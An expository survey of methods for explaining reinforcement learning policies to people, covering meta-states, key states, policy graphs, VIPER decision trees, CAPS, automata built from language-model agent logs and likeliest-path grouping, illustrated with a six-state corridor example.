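# Explaining Decision Policies to People Through Groups of States and Key States

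## What it means to explain a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for each action, and adjusts itself to collect higher scores. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines the agent's action in every situation it can meet. The policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what the agent will do over the next minute. Explaining a policy means giving a person a description that is short enough to understand but still lets them predict how the agent will behave.

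People need explanations of an agent's policy mostly for practical reasons. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, mention people who must choose between agents, people who work with one (such as a surgical robot), and people who must decide how much an agent may do on its own.

### States, actions and values

A small example will illustrate the definitions. Six states lie in a row, numbered 1 to 6, with the goal at 6. States 1 to 3 are room A, states 4 to 6 are room B, and state 3 is the doorway. The agent starts in state 1, and in each state its policy is to step right with probability 0.9 and otherwise stay put. A run ends when the agent reaches state 6.

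Such problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A state $s$ is one complete configuration of the environment, and $S$ is the set of all states. In the corridor, $S = \{1, \dots, 6\}$. An action $a$ is a choice open to the agent, drawn from a set $A$, which here contains only "right" and "stay". The reward $r = R(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the corridor, the reward is 1 for the step from 5 to 6 and 0 otherwise.

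The transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Moves in the corridor never fail, so $p(4 \mid 3, \text{right}) = 1$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Put together with the transition probabilities, it yields the policy dynamics, the moves between states that result when the agent follows its policy:

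$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a)$$

From the doorway, the agent moves to state 4 with probability 0.9 and remains in state 3 with probability 0.1.

A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, or in part of one. Its probability is the product of the chances along the way, beginning with the chance $p_0(s_0)$ of starting where it starts:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

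The straight run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. A run that pauses only once, at the doorway, has probability 0.059.

The discounted return adds up the rewards from time $t$ onward and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy notes that one can read it as an assumption that the run ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ in the corridor, the straight run earns $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, and a run with one pause earns 0.33.

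Two averages of this return come up again and again in work on explanation. The value $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows its policy from then on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a]$$

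*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses chess to explain the difference between $V$ and $Q$. $V$ scores a position under a fixed way of playing, and $Q$ scores the position together with the next move. The numbers for the corridor are as follows.

| State | $V(s)$ | $Q(s,\text{right})$ | $Q(s,\text{stay})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
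| 3 (doorway) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Staying at the doorway lowers the agent's expected return by 0.13. The agent still reaches the goal, so the loss comes entirely from the delay.

### Why the full list does not help

The corridor policy, written out in full, is a list with the same entry beside every state: right 0.9, stay 0.1. The list is complete and correct, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. It doesn't show the rooms or that the agent ends up at 6. The same list would fit an agent in a different corridor, where a right step from state 3 leads back to state 1, and that agent would circle in room A forever. Where the agent ends up depends on the transition probabilities as much as on the actions, and a list of state-action pairs leaves out those probabilities.

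Nobody could read the full list of states and actions for a realistic agent. Amir and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions and the output of many sensors. Even a very experienced driver has never met or considered many of these states, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front. A shorter list would not be enough either, because the reader would still have to work out what follows from it. Amir and colleagues cite research showing that people's mental models of machines are incomplete and unstable, and that people are poor at "running" these models forward to predict what a system will do.

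One could explain individual decisions instead of the whole policy. The most common tool for this is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the agent's input image that marks the pixels with the most influence on its action. One way to make it is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes, then repeat this for patches all over the image. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works that apply saliency maps to agents of this kind. In one of the survey's examples, from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moves right and the map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the right-hand path.

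That is a fair answer to "why right, just now?", but it doesn't show where the agent will be ten moves later, or whether its path ends in a corner with a ghost in it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, lists the failure to help explain long-term causality among the faults of saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) that an agent's actions can interact over long stretches of time, and that researchers had been using saliency maps to explain such behaviour without a body of work that tested whether the maps can do it. Researchers still typically make the maps for a few state-action pairs of a single agent and then judge them by eye, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

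The corridor is a simple example of this problem. The policy treats states 1 and 3 alike, so explanations of the steps at those two states would look the same, even though only the step at state 3 takes the agent into another room.

### Meta-states and key states

For the corridor, a person wants to hear something like "it crosses room A, goes through the doorway and carries on to the goal". That sentence treats several states as one and singles out a state that matters.

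A meta-state is a group of states that an explanation treats as one. Many papers call it an abstract state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines the grouping as a function $\phi$ that maps each state to its abstract state. In the corridor, $\phi$ maps 1, 2 and 3 to A and the rest to B. Abel's example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. An agent heading for the exit can ignore its sideways position, so each row of cells can become one abstract state, which reduces a grid of $N \times M$ cells to $M$ abstract states.

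Grouping states loses information. The chance of passing from room A to room B in one step is 0.9 at the doorway and zero in states 1 and 2, but a diagram with a single arrow from A to B can show only an average of these. Abel specifies the average by giving each state in the group a weight. Equal weights give 0.3, and they are the natural choice for this policy because a run spends about 1.1 steps on average in each of the three states. That figure is still wrong for every state it covers. A reader who trusts the arrow and knows that the agent is in state 1 will think it has a 0.3 chance of reaching room B in one step, when the chance is zero.

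Abel groups states to help agents learn and plan faster, but such groups may not be easy for a person to understand. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) shows a grouping made for compression that is hard for a person to interpret because the states in each group are scattered across a four-room grid.

A key state is a single state chosen to help explain the policy. It can be strategic or critical. Luss and colleagues use the term "strategic state" for one that serves as an intermediate goal, meaning that many of the policy's likely paths out of a meta-state pass through it. For example, every path out of room A passes through state 3. A critical state is one where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. The corridor has no good example of a critical state, because a bad action anywhere in it only delays the agent.

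### How much an explanation covers, and how well

A local explanation covers behaviour from one starting state, and a global explanation covers the whole policy. "Local" usually means explaining a single decision, as it does in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) and *TREX* (2026). Luss and colleagues use it more broadly, to mean explaining what the policy does from the agent's current state within a fixed number of moves. In this sense, a local explanation that starts at state 2 and looks two moves ahead covers states 2, 3 and 4, so it includes the doorway.

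The wider sense is more useful here because explanations of single decisions have the same problem as saliency maps. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that they can be informative at critical states but may fail to convey an agent's overall strategy. The reason for staying local is the number of states. With five actions per move, as in Pac-Man, ten moves could lead to $5^{10}$ states, nearly ten million. Luss and colleagues report that the number in practice grows as if the game had two or three actions per move, because many sequences of moves end in the same state. That would leave between about 1,000 and 59,000 states, which is a lot for a person but manageable for an algorithm grouping them.

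Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the policy does. "The agent always steps right" is a slightly unfaithful account of the corridor policy, since it is false for one step in ten. Mechanistic faithfulness is a stricter standard, the degree to which an explanation agrees with how the policy computes its choice. The sentence about the doorway describes the agent's path correctly but does badly by this standard, because the policy uses the same action probabilities in every state and makes no use of doorways. A person who took the doorway for the agent's target would wrongly expect the agent to turn around if someone moved the doorway behind it.

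*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, cautions against explanations of this sort, which are plausible but not grounded in the agent's decision process, because they can raise people's trust without justifying it. This concern applies directly to meta-states and key states. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) accepts that summaries built from abstract states or landmarks help people understand an agent's strategy, but objects that they often rely on a limited set of trajectories and typically lack a formal check of how closely they match the policy. Such checks exist, but they measure rather different things.

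Simulatability is how well a person who has seen the explanation can predict the agent's behaviour. An explanation can do well on faithfulness and badly on simulatability, or the reverse. The full list for a self-driving car would be perfectly faithful, but no one could predict anything from it. "Always steps right" is false, but a person who believes it will predict the corridor agent's next move correctly nine times in ten, and will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time when predicting that the agent reaches the goal within ten steps. Simulatability can only be measured on people, which is slow and costs money. That may be part of why so few researchers measure it. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field, 55 include a user study.

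### Three ways to shorten a policy

There are broadly three ways to turn a policy into something a person can use. The first is to group the states and describe the moves between groups, such as "the agent goes from room A to room B". The second is to pick out key states, such as "the agent passes through state 3". The third is to use runs instead of states, either by showing a few or by describing many in words, such as "the agent walks to the goal without pausing in about six runs out of ten". All three usually work post hoc, meaning they explain a finished policy from outside, however opaque it is. The alternative is to train a policy that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree.

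Saulières's survey places this work in the wider field by sorting more than 250 papers, up to 2024, first by what they explain and then by how. Of these, 176 explain the policy as a whole, 90 explain a single action, and only 13 explain a particular sequence of the agent's behaviour. Half of the 176 put the policy into a readable form such as a tree, a set of rules or a graph. Another 49 make the environment readable (its states or rewards, for example), 29 summarise the policy, and 10 offer visual tools for inspecting it.

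The three ways of shortening cut across these classes. Grouping appears among the nine works that build a graph as a stand-in for the policy and among the eight that cluster states. Key states have their own class of eight works, called "critical states", a term Saulières uses loosely enough to include landmarks that the agent seeks to reach. Thirteen works summarise a policy by showing selected sequences. Description in words has no class and appears mainly as part of other methods; four of the eight clustering works, for instance, describe each group of states in natural language. The method of Luss and colleagues both groups states and picks key states, but Saulières places it among the explanations of single actions because it starts from the agent's current state and shows what the agent's next moves lead to.

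## Grouping states by the agent's actions and expected reward

Early methods put two states into the same meta-state if either the agent's actions or its expected reward is similar in both. A person who knows what the agent does in one state then has a fair idea of what it does in the rest of the group.

Grouping states by action alone can be too coarse. The corridor agent has the same action probabilities everywhere, so this method puts the whole corridor into one meta-state. Expected reward adds detail. The value $V(s)$ rises towards the goal, so one could divide the corridor into groups by value. But the values depend only on how many steps remain. They would be the same if the wall stood between states 1 and 2, so one can't tell from them where the rooms are. This is less of a problem in most tasks, because a typical agent acts differently in different places.

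### Groups in the network's own representation

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) looked for groups of states in the last hidden layer of deep Q-networks. These networks estimate $Q(s,a)$ from the pixels of a video game and usually take the action with the highest estimate. The last hidden layer represents each state as 512 numbers, from which the network computes its estimates. The researchers recorded these numbers for 120,000 states in each of three Atari games. They then ran t-SNE, which places points on a flat map so that similar points end up close together, and coloured the map by features such as the position of the ball. A person identified the groups by looking at the coloured map.

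In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map showed that the agent digs a tunnel on the left side and then keeps the ball above the bricks for as long as it can. One group of states came from a bug in the game software that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave those states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, collects divers and surfaces for air. The map for this game showed that the agent's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two divers. Saliency maps suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies and shot at them. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned what collecting a diver means.

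Reading maps by eye takes a lot of work, so Zahavy and colleagues also built an automatic version. It produces a policy graph, a diagram whose nodes are meta-states and whose arrows are labelled with actions and transition probabilities. Each arrow stands for a whole sequence of actions that takes the agent from one group to the next. The algorithm describes each state by three numbers, its two map coordinates and the network's value estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), a companion paper, uses the same three numbers and points out that standard clustering assumes independent samples, but successive moments of a game are not independent. Zahavy and colleagues therefore assign a state to the cluster whose centre is closest to the state and its neighbours in the run, taken together, which keeps stretches of a run in one group.

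They built many such graphs, with 15 to 25 groups each, and used four scores to pick one. The scores favor tight groups, few crossings between groups, few different exits from each group, and values that agree with the network's. For the last score, they compared each group's value, computed from the graph alone, with the network's average estimate for the group, and the two were very similar. None of 10,000 graphs made from random groups scored better than the chosen one. This is decent evidence that the graph preserves expected reward, though the agent can still take different actions in states of the same group.

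How well the groups match the agent's behaviour depends heavily on how the states are described. In a small maze, an agent walks to a ball and back along overlapping routes. Clusters based on the maze coordinates mix the way out with the way back, and the resulting graph is confusing. Zahavy and colleagues separated the two trips by mirroring the coordinates of the return, and the groups then matched what the agent was doing. They argue that a deep Q-network learns a similarly helpful description by itself.

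### Groups as the leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree describes its groups of states automatically, whereas somebody has to look at the screens in a cluster on a map to describe it. Each leaf of the tree has a list of conditions, such as "the ball is left of the paddle and moving down", and a single action for all the states that meet them. Together, these states form a meta-state.

The best-known method for fitting such a tree to a trained network is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to make policies easier to check formally. It repeats four steps:

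1. Play some runs. The network plays in the first round and the latest tree plays in later rounds.
2. Record what the network would do in every state visited, and add these pairs to the data.
3. Draw a training set from the data, picking each state with probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set.

At the end it keeps the tree that performs best. Letting the tree play is important because its mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely visit, and the tree has to learn good actions for those states. An older method, DAGGER, already let the tree play, but the weighting in step 3 is new. It measures how much the agent loses if it takes the worst action. In the corridor, state 5 gets more than two and a half times the weight of state 1, since a delay reduces the expected reward more when the reward is close.

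Bastani and colleagues use a row of states to show why weights are needed. The best policy walks left along the row and steps down just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy's action in every state but one, yet earns nothing because it never steps down. A policy that always goes right earns nearly as much as the best policy, because a slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end, even though their actions differ almost everywhere. Choosing between these two policies by the number of matching actions would therefore favor the one that always goes left.

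In Atari Pong, with seven numbers as input instead of pixels, VIPER found a tree of 769 nodes that wins every point. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree of 3 nodes was enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly below the robot's network (4,014 against 4,189).

People cannot keep a decision tree with thousands of nodes in their heads. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a lack of simulatability, meaning that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves, even though it always yields the rules behind an action. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance.

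A tree can also score perfectly and still differ from the network in an important way. In a simplified Pong, where the only aim is to keep the ball in play, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. A formal check then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail there, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have expected a mistake that the network doesn't make.

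### Splitting on features and counting transitions

A tree gives the action in each group of states but not where that action leads. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, add this information in their Abstract Policy Graphs. Ideally, the agent would behave the same way from any two states in a group, now and at every later step. Checking this directly would mean following every possible future, so they use the value function as a proxy. It estimates expected future reward, and most training methods already produce one.

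The algorithm needs a deterministic policy (one fixed action per state), its value function, and a set of observed transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. It describes states by yes/no features. A small factory task, which Topin and Veloso use to introduce their test domain, illustrates the algorithm. The agent must make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 itself requires an item 4, and making anything uses up its ingredients. Item 2 is useless. Every step has a reward of −1 except the one that makes item 1, and there is no discounting. The best policy is as follows.

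| Items held, apart from item 2 | Agent's action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | make item 4 | −3 |
| 4 | make item 3 | −2 |
| 3 | make item 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | make item 1 | 0 |

Each row stands for two states, one with item 2 in stock and one without, so there are eight states in all.

The algorithm first discards transitions in which the recorded action differs from the one the policy would choose now. Such transitions are often left over from training. The algorithm then sorts the rest by action, which gives three groups here. The group for "make item 4" contains four states, from the first and third rows.

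Next it computes how important each feature $f$ is within each group $c$:

$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $p_{f0}$ is the share of the group's states that lack the feature, and $q_{f0}$ is the average value of those states; $p_{f1}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the same quantities for the states that have it. In the "make item 4" group, half the states lack item 3 and have an average value of −3, and the other half have it and average −1. The importance of item 3 is therefore $(-3 + 1) \times 0.5 = -1$. For item 2, both averages are −2, so its importance is zero.

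The algorithm then finds the importance with the largest absolute value across all groups. If that value exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the algorithm splits the group in two by the corresponding feature, recomputes the importances in both halves, and repeats the search. It stops when no importance exceeds the threshold in absolute value. With a threshold of 0.5, the example ends with four groups, one for each row of the table.

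Finally, it counts the transitions between groups. If 30 of the 100 transitions that start in one group end in another, the arrow between them gets a probability of 0.3. In the example, every arrow has probability 1, and the graph is a chain in which the agent makes item 4, item 3, item 4 again, and then item 1. The splits also provide a local explanation, since they show which features would have to change to move a state into a different group. Item 2 never appears in a split, so a supervisor can see that the agent ignores it.

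Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action, which is 1 in this domain. They interpret a feature's importance as the expected change in value when the feature flips, but their formula gives at most half that change because the square root never exceeds one half. In the example, having item 3 changes the value by 2, but its importance is only 1. This does not exceed the threshold, so the algorithm would leave the "make item 4" group whole. The graph would then show the agent making item 3 next half the time and item 1 the other half, even though its next action is always certain.

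Another weakness is that the algorithm examines one feature at a time. Suppose a state is worth 4 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. Each switch then has an importance of zero, because the average value is 2 whether that switch is on or off. The algorithm therefore doesn't split the group, even though its states differ greatly in value.

Using $V$ as a stand-in for behaviour can also hide differences. For example, a robot heading to the kitchen and one heading to the garage may take the same first step and expect the same reward. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a stricter condition by requiring states in a group to have nearly the same value for every action, not only the one the agent prefers. But this condition refers to the optimal policy, so the groups may fit the task better than they fit an agent that plays badly.

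The method is cheap to run. Its time grows at worst as

$$O(|F|^2 N)$$

for $|F|$ features and $N$ transitions. Computing all the importances takes about $|F|$ operations per transition, and a transition can go through at most $|F|$ splits, since each split settles one feature for good.

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on randomly generated factory tasks. To see whether the splits pick out the right features, they used tasks with 15 items, which have $2^{15}$ = 32,768 states, and gave the algorithm transitions from only some of those states. They then asked which features matter in a given state and checked the answers against the truth. More than 93 percent of the answers were correct when the algorithm had transitions from 10 percent of the unfinished states, and 98.7 percent were correct when it had them from 80 percent. They think the remaining errors come from the order of the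 splits, because the algorithm always splits on the most important feature first and never revises a split.

Topin and Veloso also increased the size of the tasks from 32 states to 1,073,741,824. The number of states doubles with every added item, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. This is impressive, but the domain favours the method. They kept only tasks that take about two steps per item, so even the largest takes about 60 steps. They suggest that the size of the graph depends more on the number of steps to the goal than on the number of states. They computed the policies and values by value iteration, which they ran until the values stopped changing, so the results don't show how well the method works when a trained network makes errors. Since the graph models its groups as a Markov chain, its predictions for chance-driven tasks get worse with every further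 step.

### Choosing the size of the graph and naming the groups

Graphs for larger tasks can still become too big to read, and their nodes have numbers instead of names. *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), by McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), addresses both problems.

CAPS needs fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour. For each step it records the state, the action, the state's value, the next state, and the entropy of the action probabilities, which is low when the agent strongly prefers one action. A method called CLTree then scatters artificial points evenly over the space of possible states and trains a decision tree to tell the real points from the artificial ones. To do this, the tree has to find the regions where real points are dense, which become the groups. McCalmon and colleagues include the value and the action in the clustering, because states that look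 similar don't always lead to similar behaviour.

Cutting the tree off higher up merges groups, so one tree yields a whole series of graphs, from coarse to fine. A user can step through the series or let CAPS choose. CAPS chooses the height $l$ whose set of groups $C_l$ minimises the sum

$$\zeta(C_l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \alpha\,|C_l|$$

The middle term is the average entropy of the actions within a group. It is zero when the agent takes the same action in all of a group's states. The last term penalises large graphs, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The term $\zeta$ is the value error, the average over all groups of

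$$\Big(V_{gt}(c) - \gamma \sum_{c'} P^*(c,c')\, V_{gt}(c')\Big)^2$$

where $V_{gt}(c)$ is the average value of the states in group $c$ and $P^*(c,c')$ is the share of its transitions that lead to group $c'$. If the arrows are accurate, a group's value should follow from the values of the groups that come next.

The formula leaves out the reward that the agent collects on the way, and in the corridor this changes which grouping scores better. With the two rooms as the groups, room A has an average value of 0.48, and the arrows also predict 0.48. Room B averages 0.87, but the arrows predict only 0.38 because the agent earns its reward there. Adding the average reward per step, 0.45, raises the prediction to 0.83. With the formula as printed, the value error is 0.12 for the two rooms and 0.05 for a single group covering the whole corridor, so the single group would score better even without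 a penalty on size. With the reward included, the two rooms score better. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), a longer journal version, contains the same formula, though the software may handle the reward differently.

The three terms are also in different units, so the right $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten would increase the value error a hundredfold without changing the other two terms, and CAPS might then choose a much larger graph for an agent that behaves exactly as before.

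CAPS names the groups using simple statements from the user that are true or false in any state, such as "moving left slowly". The user also sorts these statements into sets that exclude each other, for example by putting all statements about speed together. CAPS checks how often each statement is true within a group and keeps those above a chosen frequency. It joins two statements with "and" if they come from different sets and tend to be true together, and otherwise with "or".

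An earlier method by Hayes and Shah kept a statement only if it was true in every state of the group. For one group of states in the pole-balancing task, that method produced no label. CAPS described the same group as having the pole upright, the cart moving left or right, and the cart on the left or in the middle. This is better than no label, but a reader learns very little from "moving left or right." CAPS keeps a statement if it is true often enough, so a label can be false for some of the states it covers. Liu and colleagues point out that badly chosen statements harm only the labels. CAPS adds the labels after forming the groups, so the arrows and actions stay the same.

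The Mountain Car task provides an example of the finished graph. A car stands in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill. The graph shows the agent switching between accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting until the car is high on the left slope, where the agent stops accelerating and lets the car roll down and up the other side. Many people would instead expect it to accelerate right all the way. In the journal version, each node also shows the expected number of steps to the goal and an estimated probability of failure. For the node high on the left slope, the expected number of steps is 47 and the estimated probability of failure is zero.

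McCalmon and colleagues also compared their graphs with those of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues. They ran the agents for about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks and counted how often the agent's action matched the one in the graph, averaging over ten graphs per method. CAPS matched the agent's actions at least as often as the other two methods in every task except Gridworld, where the policy is so regular that Topin and Veloso's method can more or less memorise the action for each state. The results were similar for agents trained by two different algorithms, one producing stochastic policies and the other deterministic ones.

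This check is useful but not very demanding. Even a one-node graph of the corridor labeled "go right" would score 90 percent. The test does not cover the arrows, which distinguish a policy graph from a list of actions. It also counts every mismatch equally, so the policy that always goes left in Bastani and colleagues' example would score highly. A separate study with people tests whether users can read the graphs.

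### Grouping language-model agents by their last action

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, such as searching through code, editing a file and running tests. Its state includes the whole conversation so far, which rarely repeats word for word. Someone who has only the logs also lacks a value function. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by grouping all points in the logs that follow the same activity.

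Their method first reduces each message to an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent calls. Their twelve datasets have between 6 and 42 different activities. Next, the method arranges the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges all points of the tree that the agent reached by the same activity. For example, the run "user, search, edit, search, execute" has two separate points after "search", and merging them creates a loop from search to edit and back. Finally, the method removes any transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

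The result is a finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the permitted moves. It has exactly one state per activity, plus a start state. It closely resembles the policy graph, in which Topin and Veloso group states by the action the agent is about to take, so each node has a single action. Cho and colleagues instead group states by the action the agent has just taken. After "search", for example, the agent may edit, execute or search again, and the automaton shows only how often it does each.

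| Dataset | Kind of task | Runs | States | Replay fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | 1.000 |
| Mind2Web | websites | 500 | 8 | 1.000 |
| Who_and_When | several agents together | 184 | 9 | 1.000 |
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 10 | 1.000 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 1.000 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 18 | 1.000 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 1.000 |
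| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.999 |
| WebArena | websites | 8,337 | 25 | 1.000 |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.997 |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 1.000 |

Replay fitness is the share of a run that the automaton can follow before it reaches an activity it has no arrow for, averaged over runs that were not used to build it. If a run has ten activities and the automaton gets stuck at the seventh, that run's fitness is 0.6. An older algorithm, RPNI, which needs examples of impossible runs to work properly, produced automata with between 382 and 63,897 states on the same data, mostly with lower fitness.

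Scores this close to 1 do not alone prove that the automaton has captured the agent's behaviour, because an automaton with a single state that permits every activity at any time also scores 1.000. Cho and colleagues obtained such an automaton from another standard algorithm, EDSM. Their own automata are far more restrictive. On the eight labelled datasets of real runs, they reject every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9 percent of real runs with the order shuffled. The automata therefore do contain information about which activity can follow which.

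Even so, fitness only measures whether the automaton has an arrow for the agent's next action. Suppose an agent has just searched and can now edit a file or run the tests. The automaton allows both, so fitness is perfect whichever the agent picks. If the agent edits, an explanation of that choice has to give the reason, which probably lies in what the search found. The merged automaton has lost this information because every search leads to the same state, whatever the agent found.

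Next-step prediction is a harder test because it takes the frequencies on the arrows into account. Cho and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty in bits, averaged over five datasets. Knowing only how common each activity is leaves 2.44 bits, about the same as a choice among five or six equally likely options. Knowing the automaton's state lowers this to 0.93 bits, or roughly two options. A simple table of which activity follows which does equally well, to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets, because the automaton's state is just the last activity. A statistical model that looks further back in the run leaves 0.75 bits without the automaton and 0.73 with it.

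A language model predicted an agent's next activity more accurately with the automaton than with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts typical sequences from successful runs. The automaton led by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points across all eight datasets in this test. Accuracy also depended on how the automaton was described. On the retail data, it was 52.2 percent with a full listing of states and transitions, and 65.1 percent with a short list of likely next steps and continuations. Cho and colleagues used the retail data to choose the shorter format, so the 65.1 percent figure may be slightly inflated.

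In the customer-service datasets, four language models worked on the same tasks. A single automaton built from all their runs replays each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the pattern of activities more than the language model does. If they are right, such an automaton describes an agent's setting at least as much as the agent's policy.

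Fitness alone is also no better than chance at ranking runs by how likely they are to fail. Features that describe what happens in each state, such as how often the agent visits it and how many errors occur there, work much better when combined with measures of how surprising the run's transitions are. On the telecom data, a classifier with these features ranks a random successful run above a random failed one about 94 percent of the time. The automata for successful and failed coding runs in SWE-agent also look quite different. Successful runs use only 9 of the 25 states, while failed runs use all of them.

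## Grouping states by the paths the policy takes

An agent can take the same action in two states even though it is heading for different places. Instead of grouping states by action, Luss and colleagues' method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), groups them if the policy is likely to lead from one to the other. It then picks strategic states within each of these groups, which are called meta-states.

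Luss and colleagues illustrate SSX mainly with Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid with walls that form four rooms and a goal in the upper right corner. When set to form four groups, SSX reproduces the rooms almost exactly, though it uses only information about which states the policy connects and none about the walls. They contrast this with VIPER's grouping, which puts all cells with the same action together and so scatters each group across the grid. In the lower left room, for example, cells where the agent moves up split the cells where it moves right.

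The scatter probably arises because the agent's action in a given cell of an open room is often an arbitrary pick between two equally good ones. Going up and then right, for example, takes as many steps as going right and then up. Groups based on actions reproduce these arbitrary picks, while groups based on paths mostly don't, because the agent leaves the room through a doorway whichever action it picks.

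The figure is better evidence that the groups are easy to understand than that they depend on the policy. The rooms are part of the map, so a method that grouped cells by walking distance might well find them too.

### Likeliest paths

SSX starts from the policy dynamics $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$. It treats the states as points in a network and gives the arrow from $s$ to $s'$ the weight

$$-\log P_\pi(s' \mid s)$$

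The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign makes likely steps short. The shortest path between two states is therefore the most likely one, and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it.

In the corridor, a step to the right has probability 0.9 and weight 0.105. The path from state 1 to state 3 takes two of these steps, so its weight is 0.21 and its probability is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Steps to the left never happen, so their weight is infinite and there is no path from 3 back to 1.

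Luss and colleagues write $\gamma(s,s')$ for the weight of the most likely path from $s$ to $s'$ and collect these values for all pairs of states in a matrix $\Gamma$. A second matrix stores the state just before the destination on each path, which lets the algorithm recover the whole path by working backwards. For example, this state is 3 for the path from 1 to 4, and 2 for the path from 1 to 3.

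The 0.81 is the probability of the exact sequence "right, right". The probability that the agent ever reaches state 3 is 1, since a pause only delays it. These two kinds of probability can differ greatly when many routes lead to the same state. Suppose an agent in an open room moves up or right with equal probability. Six equally likely routes lead to the cell two steps up and two steps right. The agent passes through that cell with probability 0.375, but each route has a probability of only 0.0625, so the most likely path does too.

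Other measures of distance take all routes into account. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the commute distance, which is the expected time for a random walk to travel from one point to another and back. It shrinks when many short routes connect the points. It would need some change to work in the corridor, because the agent never comes back.

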